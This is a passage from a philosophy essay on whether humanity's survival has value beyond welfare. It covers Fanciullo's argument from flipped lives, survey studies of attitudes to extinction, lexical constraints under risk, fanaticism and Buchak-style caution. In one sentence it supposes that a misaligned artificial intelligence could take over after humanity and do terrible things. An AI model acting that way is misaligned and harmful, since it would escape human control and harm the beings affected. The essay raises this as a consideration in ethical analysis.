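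A second solution is to require survival only when people have decent lives. This rules out M but perhaps not a version of V with one tortured life. It is also hard to say what counts as decent. If *every* life must be decent, the condition is at least as strict as a ban on torture. If only the total matters, as in Fanciullo's conditional value views, the happiness of most people could justify torturing the rest.

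A limit on the *proportion* of terrible lives may seem more reasonable. Mogensen thinks most people would regret the end of sentient life if the future would be good for a high enough proportion of people. But adding happy people can satisfy such a limit without helping the victims or reducing their number. If the limit is 1%, a future with two million tortured people out of 100 million fails, then passes if we add another 100 million happy people. A limit on the *number* of terrible lives avoids this problem, but a large enough population would exceed it even if torture were extremely rare.

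The third solution gives each value a finite weight. Suppose the survival of valuers is worth 150 units and each tortured life subtracts 200 in addition to the victim's own loss of welfare. V then scores 850 with one tortured life and 50 with five. With six it scores −150, so E is better. M scores at most −750 and is also worse than E. The weights are arbitrary, but the pattern fits what many people believe about terrible lives, that some do not make the whole future regrettable but enough of them would.

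Anyone who takes this approach has to accept the conclusion of the spectrum argument. If torture has a finite weight and each mild pain has a fixed smaller one, enough mild pains outweigh torture, and enough happiness can make up for it. Neither survival nor the avoidance of suffering is then a constraint. Someone who finds that unacceptable could combine the second and third solutions, weighing suffering against happiness to decide whether a future is decent enough, and requiring survival whenever it is. But then one additional mild pain could be enough to remove the requirement, and the no-compensation view was hard to believe because it had the same kind of abrupt cutoff.

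## How much welfare may be given up for survival

Anyone who gives survival a finite weight has to say what the weight is. The 150 units in the examples so far are arbitrary, and a defender could as easily have picked 15 or 15 million. Fanciullo thinks this is a serious problem for every additional value view. He argues that survival has either so little weight that it hardly ever matters or a weight nobody can justify.

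### Flipping lives one by one

The argument compares four outcomes:

- **A:** People go on being born indefinitely, and all their lives are miserable.
- **B:** Humanity goes extinct. Nobody dies early, but people stop being born, and the last generation dies out in about 2200.
- **C:** People go on being born indefinitely, and all their lives are barely not worth living.
- **D:** People go on being born indefinitely, and all their lives are barely worth living.

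Fanciullo expects defenders of additional values to prefer B to C as well as to A, since they usually want humanity to continue only if people's lives are decent. He also expects nearly everyone to prefer D to B, because in D the lives are good and humanity survives. People who believe in a critical level may disagree about D, but he rejects their view because of its sadistic implications.

He then connects D to C through a series of outcomes, each with one more barely bad life in place of a barely good one. Suppose there are 100 future people, each with a welfare level of +1 or −1. Each step lowers total welfare by 2 units, from 100 in D to −100 in C. Since D is better than extinction and C is worse, continuing must stop being better than extinction at some point in the series. The table shows the value of continuing near the middle of the series if survival adds nothing, 1 unit or 10 units.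 Extinction has a value of 0.

| Good lives out of 100 | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 49 | −2 | −1 | 8 |
| 46 | −8 | −7 | 2 |
| 45 | −10 | −9 | 0 |
| 44 | −12 | −11 | −2 |

The crucial case has 49 good lives, where total welfare has just become negative. Suppose a defender of additional values says that this future is not better than extinction, as someone with a bonus of 1 would. The added value of survival then changes the verdict only when exactly 50 lives are good, where the total view ranks survival and extinction equally. Fanciullo objects that humanity's supposed "final" or "ultimate" value then amounts to the difference between one person's life being barely good and barely bad, and he wonders why anyone would bother to add it to the theory.

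Suppose instead that the future with 49 good lives is better than extinction. The defender then has to say at what number of good lives this stops being true. With a bonus of 10, continuing is better when more than 45 lives are good, and with a bonus of 20, when more than 40 are. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose any particular number.

The argument doesn't depend on how C is ranked. A defender who thinks humanity should continue even in C presumably thinks there is some level of misery at which it should not. Fanciullo can replace the lives in C with lives at that level, replace those in D with equally good lives, and repeat the argument.

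### The retreat to imprecise equality

A defender might reply that continuing and going extinct are too different to rank precisely, much as defenders of neutrality say about outcomes with different populations. Fanciullo borrows Parfit's term for this relation, imprecise equality, along with his example. In Parfit's example, neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more good paper from Einstein would not have made him the greater.

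The futures with 49 and 48 good lives might both be imprecisely equal to extinction, even though the first is better than the second. The defender would then reject the total view's conclusion that extinction is better than both, without having to claim that either is better than extinction.

Fanciullo answers that the problem recurs further down the series. Defenders will still want to say that C is worse than extinction, so imprecise equality has to end at some point. The only principled place he can think of is the last step, because C is the only future in the series with no good lives to set against the bad ones. He finds it hard to believe that it ends there, and he seems right. If 100 barely bad lives are worse than extinction, then 99 barely bad lives and one barely good life should be worse too.

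He doesn't claim to have refuted additional value views, since survival might have a definite weight that people can't discover. But he thinks we should be suspicious of a value whose implications we can't work out, especially when the view that only welfare counts gives a clear answer in every case.

### How much a tie-breaker can be worth

The complaint that a tie-breaker must have very little value depends on comparing each future only with extinction. Suppose survival is worth 150 units, but only when total welfare isn't negative. In the series from D to C, this bonus changes the verdict only when exactly 50 lives are good, just as a bonus of 1 does. But when we compare V, which has 900 units of welfare, with W, which has 1,000, the bonus of 150 puts V ahead by 50, whereas a bonus of 1 leaves W ahead by 99.

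The difference also affects how much welfare people alive now should give up for survival. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) similarly compares the importance of avoiding an existential catastrophe with that of improving the current generation's welfare. Suppose people today could secure a future with 10 units of welfare by giving up 50 units of their own. On the total view, this would make things worse. With the conditional bonus, the future is worth 160 units, so giving up anything less than that would be worthwhile.

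Fanciullo has moved towards this kind of view. In 2024 he wrote that conditional value views face "major worries". In a later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes them from outright value views, which give survival additional value unconditionally. He now thinks that recent attacks on additional values are a problem for outright views, and that many conditional views can avoid them entirely, although conditional views still face a separate challenge.

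One difficulty for the simplest conditional view is that a small loss of welfare can greatly reduce the value of the future. With 50 good lives out of 100, the future is worth 150. With 49, it is worth −2. Turning one barely good life into a barely bad one therefore lowers the future's value by 152 units, although total welfare falls by only 2. A defender could avoid this sudden drop by phasing in the bonus, for example by adding three units for each unit of positive total welfare, up to a maximum of 150. V would still receive the full bonus and beat W. A future with exactly 50 good lives would receive no bonus, so survival would no longer break even that tie, though it would still matter a great deal in other comparisons. The defender would then have to justify two numbers, the rate and the maximum.

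Few other philosophers have replied to the argument so far. Scopus, a citation database, lists three works that cite Fanciullo's 2024 paper. Owen Clifton's *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025) raises a separate doubt about additional values. According to its abstract, the utilitarian account can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not, because a dystopia may contain more happiness overall. For instance, 1,000 people with one unit of happiness each have more in total than nine people with 100 units each (1,000 units compared with 900).

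Clifton concludes that using the value of rational activity to explain the difference faces similar but stronger objections. One is that we have reason to make existing people rational, but no reason to create rational people. The point about dystopias also seems to apply, since people in a dystopia can reason as well as anyone else. If both futures receive the same bonus for containing rational beings, the dystopia stays 100 units ahead however large the bonus is. Explaining why the utopia matters more would require a bonus that depends on how good people's lives are, as in conditional value views.

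### Whether other values have exchange rates

Fanciullo wants a reason to weigh survival at 10 units rather than 20. Few people could give such a reason for other pairs of values. A doctor may care about both honesty and kindness without knowing exactly how much distress would justify a lie. A city that lowers its speed limit gives up some convenience for safety without a theory of how many lost minutes are as bad as a broken leg. If a value were suspect whenever we lacked a principled way to weigh it, almost everyone who thinks that more than one thing matters would hold suspect values.

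The view that only welfare counts also needs exchange rates. It gives clear answers about the series from D to C only because the lives in it already have scores. If a woman has a painful illness, an absorbing job and one close friend, we have to weigh the pain against the work and the friendship to decide whether her life is barely good or barely bad. Even a hedonist has to weigh a short, severe pain against a long, mild pleasure. Deciding which lives are above zero is no easier than deciding how much survival is worth, even though zero looks like a natural cut-off.

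The two cases still differ, because we have less evidence about the weight of survival than about the weight of friendship or pain. People often make trade-offs within their own lives, such as accepting a painful operation so that they can keep working, and they can say afterwards whether it was worth it. The woman may be able to tell us whether her job makes up for the pain. But nobody has exchanged humanity's survival for something else and then compared the results. This lack of evidence is a good reason to be unsure how much weight survival has, but only a weak reason to think it has none.

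### A vague cut-off

Defenders could also say that the weight of survival is vague. Suppose it is somewhere between 5 and 15 units, with no fact about exactly where. Continuing is then definitely better than extinction if at least 48 of the 100 lives are good, and definitely worse if at most 42 are. If 43 to 47 are good, there is no definite answer. Someone could still ask why the unclear range starts at 43 and not 44, but the same question arises for vague words like "tall", and it doesn't make us doubt that some people are tall.

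Appealing to vagueness works better here than against spectrum arguments about pain, where a tiny drop in intensity has to make an enormous difference. With an unconditional bonus of 10, continuing is worth 2 units when 46 lives are good and −2 when 44 are, so putting the cut-off slightly too high or too low would be only a small mistake.

However, vagueness excuses defenders only from giving an exact figure. They still have to explain why the range is 5 to 15 units and not 5 billion to 15 billion, which would lead to very different choices. They could try to narrow the range by starting with cases they feel sure about. Suppose someone is confident that these 100 people should exist if 49 of the lives would be good, and that they should not if only 20 would be. Her bonus must then be more than 2 units and less than 60. This range is wide but not arbitrary, since it follows from her own judgements.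 The method won't persuade anyone who doesn't share those judgements, though philosophers rely on it for most other moral questions.

### Larger populations and longer histories

If each of *N* lives is worth +1 or −1 and survival adds a bonus of *b*, continuing is better than extinction when more than (*N* − *b*)/2 of the lives are good. A bonus of 10 seems substantial when there are 100 people, because continuing is better even if only 46 of them have good lives. With 10,000 people, more than 49.95% of the lives must be good, and with a million, more than 49.9995%. The bonus always offsets five lives changing from good to bad, but five lives are a smaller share of a larger population.

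This affects Fanciullo's own example, in which people go on being born indefinitely. Over a long enough future, someone who adds a fixed bonus of 10, or even 10 billion, would agree with the total view in almost every case. Even if a defender chose a large bonus so that it would be more than a tie-breaker, it would do little more than break ties.

A fixed bonus for survival also makes little difference when the future is very good. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* defines an existential catastrophe as any near-future event that would drastically reduce the later population of the civilisation that began with humanity. This includes an event that left people living on Earth for a very long time but stopped them from ever settling other star systems. If most future people would have lived around other stars, the total view counts that event as nearly as bad as extinction. A survival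 bonus makes extinction comparatively worse, because humanity would survive the other event, but a bonus of 150 would be insignificant beside trillions of missing lives.

Suppose instead that the bonus grows with time, at 10 units for every century humanity lasts. This fits the idea that a longer human history is better, which Frick's argument supports. If 100 people live in each century, continuing is better when more than 45% of lives are good, whether humanity lasts one century or a thousand. But a larger population can still make the bonus negligible. With 10,000 people in each century, the required share of good lives rises to 49.95% again.

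A bonus that grows with time also has the troubling consequence that any amount of net misery could be worth accepting, provided that it is spread thinly enough over time. Suppose 46 of the 100 people in every century have good lives and 54 have bad ones. Each century then has a total welfare of −8 and a bonus of 10. After a thousand centuries, total welfare is −8,000 but the bonuses add up to 10,000, so this history is better than extinction, and it would be better still if it lasted a million centuries. A defender could give later centuries smaller bonuses, with 10 for the first, 5 for the second, 2.5 for the third and so on. But these bonuses never add up to more than 20, so the net misery of a long enough history would outweigh them.

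The remaining option is to make the bonus grow with the number of people. A bonus of 0.1 for each life comes to 10 units for 100 people and 100,000 for a million, and it keeps the required share at 45% whatever the population. But this is the same as raising everyone's score by 0.1, so a person at level −0.05, whose life isn't worth living, would make the world better by existing. Those who value humanity for its own sake usually deny wanting as many people as possible, but this version would give them a reason to want more even when the extra lives were slightly bad.

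The cut-off is different for defenders who think that extra happy lives don't make the world better. On the simplest version of the procreation asymmetry, each bad life subtracts 1 and each good life adds nothing. A bonus of 10 then makes continuing better only if fewer than ten of the 100 lives are bad. The cut-off is therefore 90 good lives, compared with 50 on the total view, even though survival has additional value. Fanciullo presumes that this additional value would lower the cut-off, but that follows only if good lives can make up for bad ones. Frick avoids this high cut-off because he doesn't add up lives in this way. He still has to say when bad lives would outweigh the reason to keep humanity going, and he can't work that out by simple addition.

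### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

The argument about flipped lives relies on judgements that Fanciullo finds clear and on guesses about what his opponents would say. Psychologists have asked larger groups of people how bad extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. Their three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

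Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference in badness was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%. They ran the study with 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

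Other versions of the question changed one thing at a time. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

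| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the increases among the British and American participants were statistically significant except the American increase for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who answer the basic question focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad, and those who expected a better future tended to rate extinction as worse. Respondents were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

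The low figures for the basic question don't show that most people give survival no additional value. The first catastrophe kills 80% of the population, and going from there to extinction kills another 20%. If all deaths count equally, the second difference is greater only if the loss of the future is worse than the deaths of 60% of the population, or nearly five billion people today. Someone who thinks survival is worth as much as four billion lives would therefore still agree with the majority that the first difference is greater.

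The utopian version doesn't show why people care about the future either. Participants read that future lives would be much happier, but also that extinction would mean losing "all of human knowledge and culture", so they may have been responding to the lost happiness, the lost culture or both. The total view and additional value views disagree about exactly these losses. A survey could test Fanciullo's assumptions much more directly by describing a future in which humanity survives but about half of the lives are barely bad, which none of the versions did.

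Schubert and colleagues warn that the answers to the basic question may not be people's considered views. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which might mean careful thought leads people to that conclusion. The existential risk group's answers are weaker evidence because the researchers recruited people who already thought preventing such risks was the most important cause.

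### How preventing extinction compares with other aims

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how much priority people would give to preventing extinction. The studies included 143 participants in China and about 2,000 in the United States. In three of the studies, 66% to 70% of participants said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within the next hundred years. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% thought it would be good.

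When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought that 11% of global income should go towards it. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight aims, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Answers also varied more about extinction than about any other aim.

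The rankings show what people want governments to work on, which depends on much more than how valuable survival is. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than poor healthcare may still put healthcare first because they think extinction is unlikely or hard to prevent. Others may believe that they owe more to people who are suffering now, which Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine closely. The rankings therefore don't show that people think better healthcare would be worth the end of humanity.

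The answers also seem to depend on how researchers ask the question. In two of the studies, participants used a scale from −3 to 3 to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five ordinary aims, with positive numbers favouring extinction prevention. In the comparison groups, which received no training or extra questions, the average was 0.54 in one study and −0.68 in the other. Both groups were American, and the studies took place two months apart. The questions were in a different order and somewhat reworded, which may explain the difference. If people don't have a stable view about which side should receive more, a survey like this can't show exactly how much welfare they would exchange for survival.

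Participants' reasons may be more informative. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The first is close to what defenders of additional values say. On average, participants also thought that extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering. This shows that people other than philosophers hold additional values, but popularity doesn't make those values true. People might hold them because of the status quo bias that critics see in conservatism.

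Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% among the 185 Americans and 40% among the Chinese participants, while their median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. In a further study of 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people. Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't significantly change how participants divided resources between extinction and other aims.

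In the last study, some participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. They gave extinction no more priority than untrained participants did, and their median threshold was 20%, compared with 22%. These thresholds are poor evidence of how much people value survival, because changing them, or teaching people to calculate with them, had little effect on what people chose.

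## Whether a fixed constraint makes sense under risk

Anyone who asks how likely extinction must be before preventing it comes first assumes that people may tolerate some risk of it. A strict constraint seems to allow none, since it requires humanity to continue no matter what anyone would gain by ending it. That requirement is clear enough if people know which of their options would end humanity, but in practice they don't. A pandemic or an asteroid could end humanity whatever anyone decides, so every option carries some chance of breaking the constraint.

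*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers how people who hold that one consideration always beats another could treat such chances. They could forbid an act only when it is certain to violate the constraint. But almost nothing is certain to end humanity, so this rule would let people switch on a machine with a 99.9% chance of doing so if it offered enough welfare. They could instead forbid any chance of a violation, or any chance above some limit.

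### When the smallest difference in probability decides

A ban on any chance of ending humanity would forbid every option, including doing nothing. The natural fix is to choose whichever option gives humanity the best chance of surviving, and to consider welfare only to break ties.

Suppose policy S has a 99% chance of keeping humanity going and yields 1,000 units of welfare if it does. Policy R has a 99.0001% chance and yields 1 unit. Neither yields anything if humanity ends. The rule requires R because it raises the chance of survival by one in a million, even though R has an expected welfare of about 0.99 units and S has 990.

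Calling the end of humanity infinitely bad makes things worse. The philosopher Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that an infinite loss stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability. If a patient's death were infinitely bad, a doctor choosing between drugs with a 20%, a 1% and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient would have no reason to prefer the safest. Smith avoids this by scoring each option separately on the more important value and the less important one, and using the second score only to break ties on the first. The doctor can now rank the drugs, but R still beats S. If lives take priority over headaches in this way, it is wrong to drive to a pharmacy to relieve any number of headaches, because the drive might kill someone.

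The less important value therefore stops mattering, because two real policies almost never have exactly the same chance of meeting a constraint. Huemer makes the same point about Parfit's suggestion that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of the best things in life. Almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if you pay them to try. If any such chance took priority, all charitable money should go to training artists rather than to people whose lives are barely worth living.

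### Risks that pass singly and fail together

A limit on the risk seems more sensible. People might accept up to a 1% chance of ending humanity for a large enough benefit, but never more. An obvious objection is that 1% is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a limit for people who believe in absolute duties. The argument uses the principle, which is hard to deny, that we should reject an option if another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level.

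We can apply this to a project that has a probability *p* of ending humanity. If it would end humanity, refraining fulfils an absolute duty, which ranks above any ordinary good, and going ahead ranks below any ordinary bad. If the project is harmless, going ahead is worth 20 and refraining is worth 5. The chance of reaching at least 20 is then *p* for refraining and 1 − *p* for going ahead. Refraining is at least as likely as going ahead to reach every level of value only if *p* is at least one half. This limit is not arbitrary, but it is far too high for anyone who wants to protect humanity, because the argument does not rule out a project with a 49% chance of causing extinction.

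Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem that affects any probability limit, however high or low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their case of two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them. You may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is endangering others by accident, and you don't know which kind either skier is. The chance that a given skier is innocent may be just under the limit, while the chance that at least one is innocent is over it. Each shooting is then permitted when considered on its own, but shooting both is not.

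The same thing happens with risks to humanity. Suppose two laboratories want to run experiments, each with an independent 0.6% chance of ending humanity. Under a 1% limit on each decision, a government may approve either experiment, even if it also approves the other. But approving both carries a risk of 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, so the government could approve them in separate laws but not in a single law, although the danger would be the same. If it approved one such experiment every decade for a thousand years, humanity would have only about a 55% chance of surviving them all.

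### Judging plans, intentions and stakes

One reply is to apply the limit to whole plans. Approving the second experiment is then wrong if the government has approved the first, and the two laws no longer get different treatment. Huemer objects that this makes the limit far too strict for long series of acts. Even if a court system convicted people only when the chance of their innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, after millions of trials it would almost certainly have punished someone innocent. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the plan. If we count everyone's, a jury must demand stronger evidence because of what earlier juries did. If we count only a person's own acts, two jurors at the same trial may need different standards of proof.

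The same difficulty arises with long-term survival. If humanity ran a 0.01% risk of extinction each year, it would use up a total allowance of 1% in about a century. People in the next century could then take no risks at all. They might argue that the earlier dangers have passed and start a new allowance. But if every generation does this, the allowance no longer limits the total risk.

Some defenders of constraints apply the limit separately to each person whose rights are at risk. Huemer objects that a 10% limit would then forbid a soldier to shoot one man who had a 10.1% chance of being innocent. But it would let him destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent people, because each person's risk would be only 10%. Separate limits also cannot help a constraint that protects humanity's survival, since all the risks threaten the same humanity.

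In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach considers theories that forbid some risky acts and permit others, always give a verdict, and judge each act by its own riskiness without comparing it with the alternatives. Lee-Stronach proves that any such theory must sometimes give different verdicts on the same risks taken separately and together, and argues that constraints can avoid this if they compare the available options. For survival, the simplest comparative rule is to minimise the chance of extinction. That rule is consistent about the two laboratories, since it forbids either experiment if refusing is safer, but the same rule led to the choice of R.

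Another reply is that the constraint governs what people intend. It would then forbid aiming at the end of humanity, as a goal or as a means, but not accepting a risk of it as a side effect. People usually know what they are trying to do, so even a total ban might leave them free to act. Huemer asks how such a rule would apply to a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot could claim that he did not intend to kill *innocent* people, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone there had been a soldier. To condemn him, we have to say that he had good enough reason to think they were innocent, which requires saying how probable their innocence must be.

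A rule against intending human extinction would permit most of the acts that put humanity at risk, because hardly anyone wants humanity to end. People who build dangerous weapons usually want security or power. The rule could add Aquinas's requirement of a proportionate benefit, but that would mean weighing benefits against risks again.

Martin Smith suggests that people may ignore a risk below some negligible level, which might depend on what is at stake and how much time they have to decide. They cross out every outcome whose probability is below that level, adjust the remaining probabilities and then rank the options in dictionary order. This permits the drive to the pharmacy, but it doesn't justify choosing S. The chance of extinction is 1% under S and 0.9999% under R. If the negligible level is 0.1%, both risks count, and R still ranks higher because its risk is lower by one in a million.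 The method also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we described a 1% chance of extinction as a thousand different disasters with a probability of 0.001% each, we could ignore all of them.

Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If breaking a constraint for certain has a finite weight, a chance *p* of breaking it has *p* times that weight. Suppose the end of humanity counts as −10,000 units, in addition to the welfare it prevents. S then scores 990 − 100, or 890, and R scores about −99. Each laboratory's experiment lowers the score by 60 units and the two together lower it by almost 120, so 1% is no longer a threshold. But enough welfare could now justify even the certain end of humanity.

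Lazar and Lee-Stronach's proposal avoids this last result. Suppose the value of extra welfare approaches 100 but never reaches it, while ending humanity counts as −1,000. No amount of welfare can then justify certain extinction, but enough of it can justify a risk below 10%. Now take two projects that each carry a 6% risk of extinction and would each be worth 90 on its own. Either is worth doing alone, since 90 is more than the expected loss of 60. Doing both is not, because together they are worth less than 100 and the expected loss is about 116. This is no longer paradoxical, because once people have done one project, the other adds less than 10, so each is worth doing only without the other.

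I think this is the most plausible way to keep a constraint under risk. With these figures, it forbids any risk of 10% or more, whatever the benefit, and weighs smaller risks against benefits. But it requires a ceiling on the value of welfare, which is hard to accept if each extra happy person matters as much as the last.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Those who think only welfare counts may want a ceiling too. If they maximise expected total welfare, they would have to give up saving a million lives for certain in exchange for a 1 in 10^20 chance of creating 10^30 equally good ones, since the expected number is ten billion. They would also have to give up V, with its 900 units, for a gamble with a one in a million chance of a trillion units and extinction otherwise. Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity would forbid that second gamble.

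Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, it prefers that probability of some large enough prize. Such a theory also lets a tiny chance of vast suffering outweigh any sure benefit. Lexical priority has a similar fault in a more extreme form. On the total view, doubling the prize makes up for halving its probability, but under lexical priority no amount of welfare makes up for even a one-in-a-million chance of losing the higher-priority value.

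There is a good argument for accepting fanaticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Kacper Kowalczyk. Suppose you can either give one unit of welfare to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one in a million chance of giving all of them 1.1 units. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get more from the second option, so the second seems better. The second option will almost certainly help nobody, though, and the argument works for any number of people.

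The case against fanaticism uses gambles that have no largest prize. One such gamble offers a one in two chance of 2 units of welfare, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A person who maximises expected welfare should prefer this gamble to any prize it could give, so whatever she wins, she should be willing to give it up, and a little more, to play again.

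People could avoid fanaticism by ignoring small probabilities, but many small probabilities can add up. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) finds it plausible that one person's donation has at most a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a nuclear war. If every donor ignored such chances, nobody would give, even if the donations together would make a war much less likely.

The other option is to bound value. MacAskill's Saturation View does this by limiting how much value each kind of experience can add. A theory could also limit how much any total counts in decisions. Suppose saving *n* lives has a value of *n*/(*n* + 1,000). Saving 100,000 people for certain is then worth about 0.9901, which is more than a 99% chance of saving any number of people, however large. It is hard to believe that a 1% chance of failure could matter more than trillions of lives.

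Mogensen points out a stranger consequence. A natural bounded scale follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero and flattens out towards a ceiling and a floor. A simple version scores a total welfare of *v* as 1/(1 + e^(−*v*/100)). Suppose that humanity's survival has an even chance of adding or subtracting 100 units, and that extinction adds nothing. Whether survival is better than extinction then depends on how much welfare there is elsewhere in the universe.

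| Welfare elsewhere | Score if humanity ends | Expected score if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| −200 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Extinction is better if distant planets are full of happy creatures, and survival is better if they are full of miserable ones, even though humanity is the same in both cases. Mogensen notes that the effect may be negligible if the curve is almost straight over the range that humanity can affect, but nobody knows whether it is.

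### Whether caution favours extinction

Many people think we should be especially careful to avoid the worst outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that allows this without a ceiling on value. In this theory, a gamble is worth the value of its worst possible outcome plus a weighted gain for each step up to the next better outcome. The weight is *r*(*p*), a function of the probability *p* of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of 0 or 100 units is worth only 25, because the gain of 100 gets a weight of one quarter.

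The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used this theory to argue that people who care only about how good outcomes are, and who are cautious on behalf of future generations, should prefer extinction. Mogensen gives the figures from Pettigrew's model, in which one unit is a year of life at a very high level of welfare.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 10^−7 | −10^19 |
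| Extinction within the century | 10^−2 | 10^4 |
| Mediocre, or good but short | Almost 0.99 | 10^11 |
| Long and very happy | 10^−5 | 10^19 |

In an ordinary expected value calculation, the happy future adds 10^14 units and the miserable one subtracts only 10^12, so survival is far better than extinction. Squaring the probabilities makes extinction better. The happy future's probability of 10^−5 becomes a weight of 10^−10, so it adds only 10^9 units. The probability of avoiding the miserable future is 1 − 10^−7, and squaring it roughly doubles the weight on the miserable future, which then subtracts about 2 × 10^12 units. Mediocre futures add about 10^11, too little to offset that loss.

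Mogensen rejects both the argument for such caution and the model. Buchak reasons that we don't know how future people feel about risk, so we should impose only risks that no reasonable person among them could reject. Mogensen replies that this principle is about respecting people, not about which outcomes are better. He constructs a lottery in which two cautious people both prefer one option, although the other gives higher total welfare whichever ticket comes up. It is also unclear how to apply the principle to people who may never exist, since they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist.

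He objects that the model treats extinction as safe. Wild animals could go on suffering after humanity has gone, and another species or a misaligned artificial intelligence could take over and do terrible things. Uncertainty about welfare elsewhere in the universe also matters. Mogensen supposes a 60% chance that there is none, a 20% chance of 10^25 units and a 20% chance of −10^25. With Pettigrew's other figures unchanged, survival is then better even if *r* raises probabilities to the twenty-first power. This is because every option now includes the same large background risk, which brings the cautious person's choices closer to those of someone who maximises expected value.

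The point about animals and successors is more convincing than the calculation, which depends on very rough guesses about life elsewhere. But even if Mogensen is right on both counts, caution doesn't support a survival constraint. Being cautious means giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, and if only welfare counts, the worst outcome is a long and miserable future. Caution is a reason to put avoiding extinction ahead of almost everything else only if we already think extinction is as bad as such a future.

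### Keeping the choice open

People who are unsure what is valuable have another reason for caution. If humanity continues and people later discover that it should not, they may still be able to stop having children, whereas nobody could correct the mistake if humanity had wrongly been allowed to end. So even someone who doubts that survival has any value of its own might treat it as a nearly binding constraint for now.

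Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1,000 units or −1,000, depending on which moral theory is true. If people had to make a final decision today about whether humanity survives, survival would have an expected value of zero. Now suppose they can continue, losing 10 units, find out which theory is true, and bring humanity to a peaceful end if the future would be bad. Survival is then worth 500 − 10, or 490 units. Mogensen makes the general point that it can be worth giving up some value to get evidence about which moral theory is true.

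The calculation assumes that people would certainly stop a bad future, but they might never learn the truth, or might learn it and carry on. The table shows how likely they must be to stop a bad future for survival to be worthwhile, if a good future is still worth 1,000 units.

| Value of the bad future | Chance of stopping it must be above |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 2% |
| −10,000 | 90% |
| −100,000 | 99% |

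If the worst that can happen is about as bad as the best is good, even a slim chance of correcting a mistake is enough. If the future may be very bad, people need to be almost sure that they would end it. But they have the least reason for confidence in that case, because those who suffer most may be animals or people with no power, those in charge may benefit from the arrangement, and a society may fix its values so firmly that nobody can change them.

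People who are unsure about morality also need a way to combine the theories they find plausible. One approach multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, then adds up the results. This brings back fanaticism, because a person with 1% confidence in a theory on which extinction is infinitely bad would have to follow that theory whatever the others imply. Someone with 1% confidence that extreme suffering is infinitely bad would have an equally overwhelming reason to accept extinction if it prevented such suffering.

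Even without infinite values, Mogensen thinks the method tends towards pessimism. If you are 70% confident in the total view and 30% confident in a critical level of 10, you should act roughly as if the critical level were 3. Lives at welfare level 2 then count against survival. Other theories of this additive kind can raise the effective critical level but not lower it below zero, since no plausible one has a negative critical level. Some confidence in the average view might cancel the effect, but it is hard to compare the size of a gain on one theory with that of a loss on the other.

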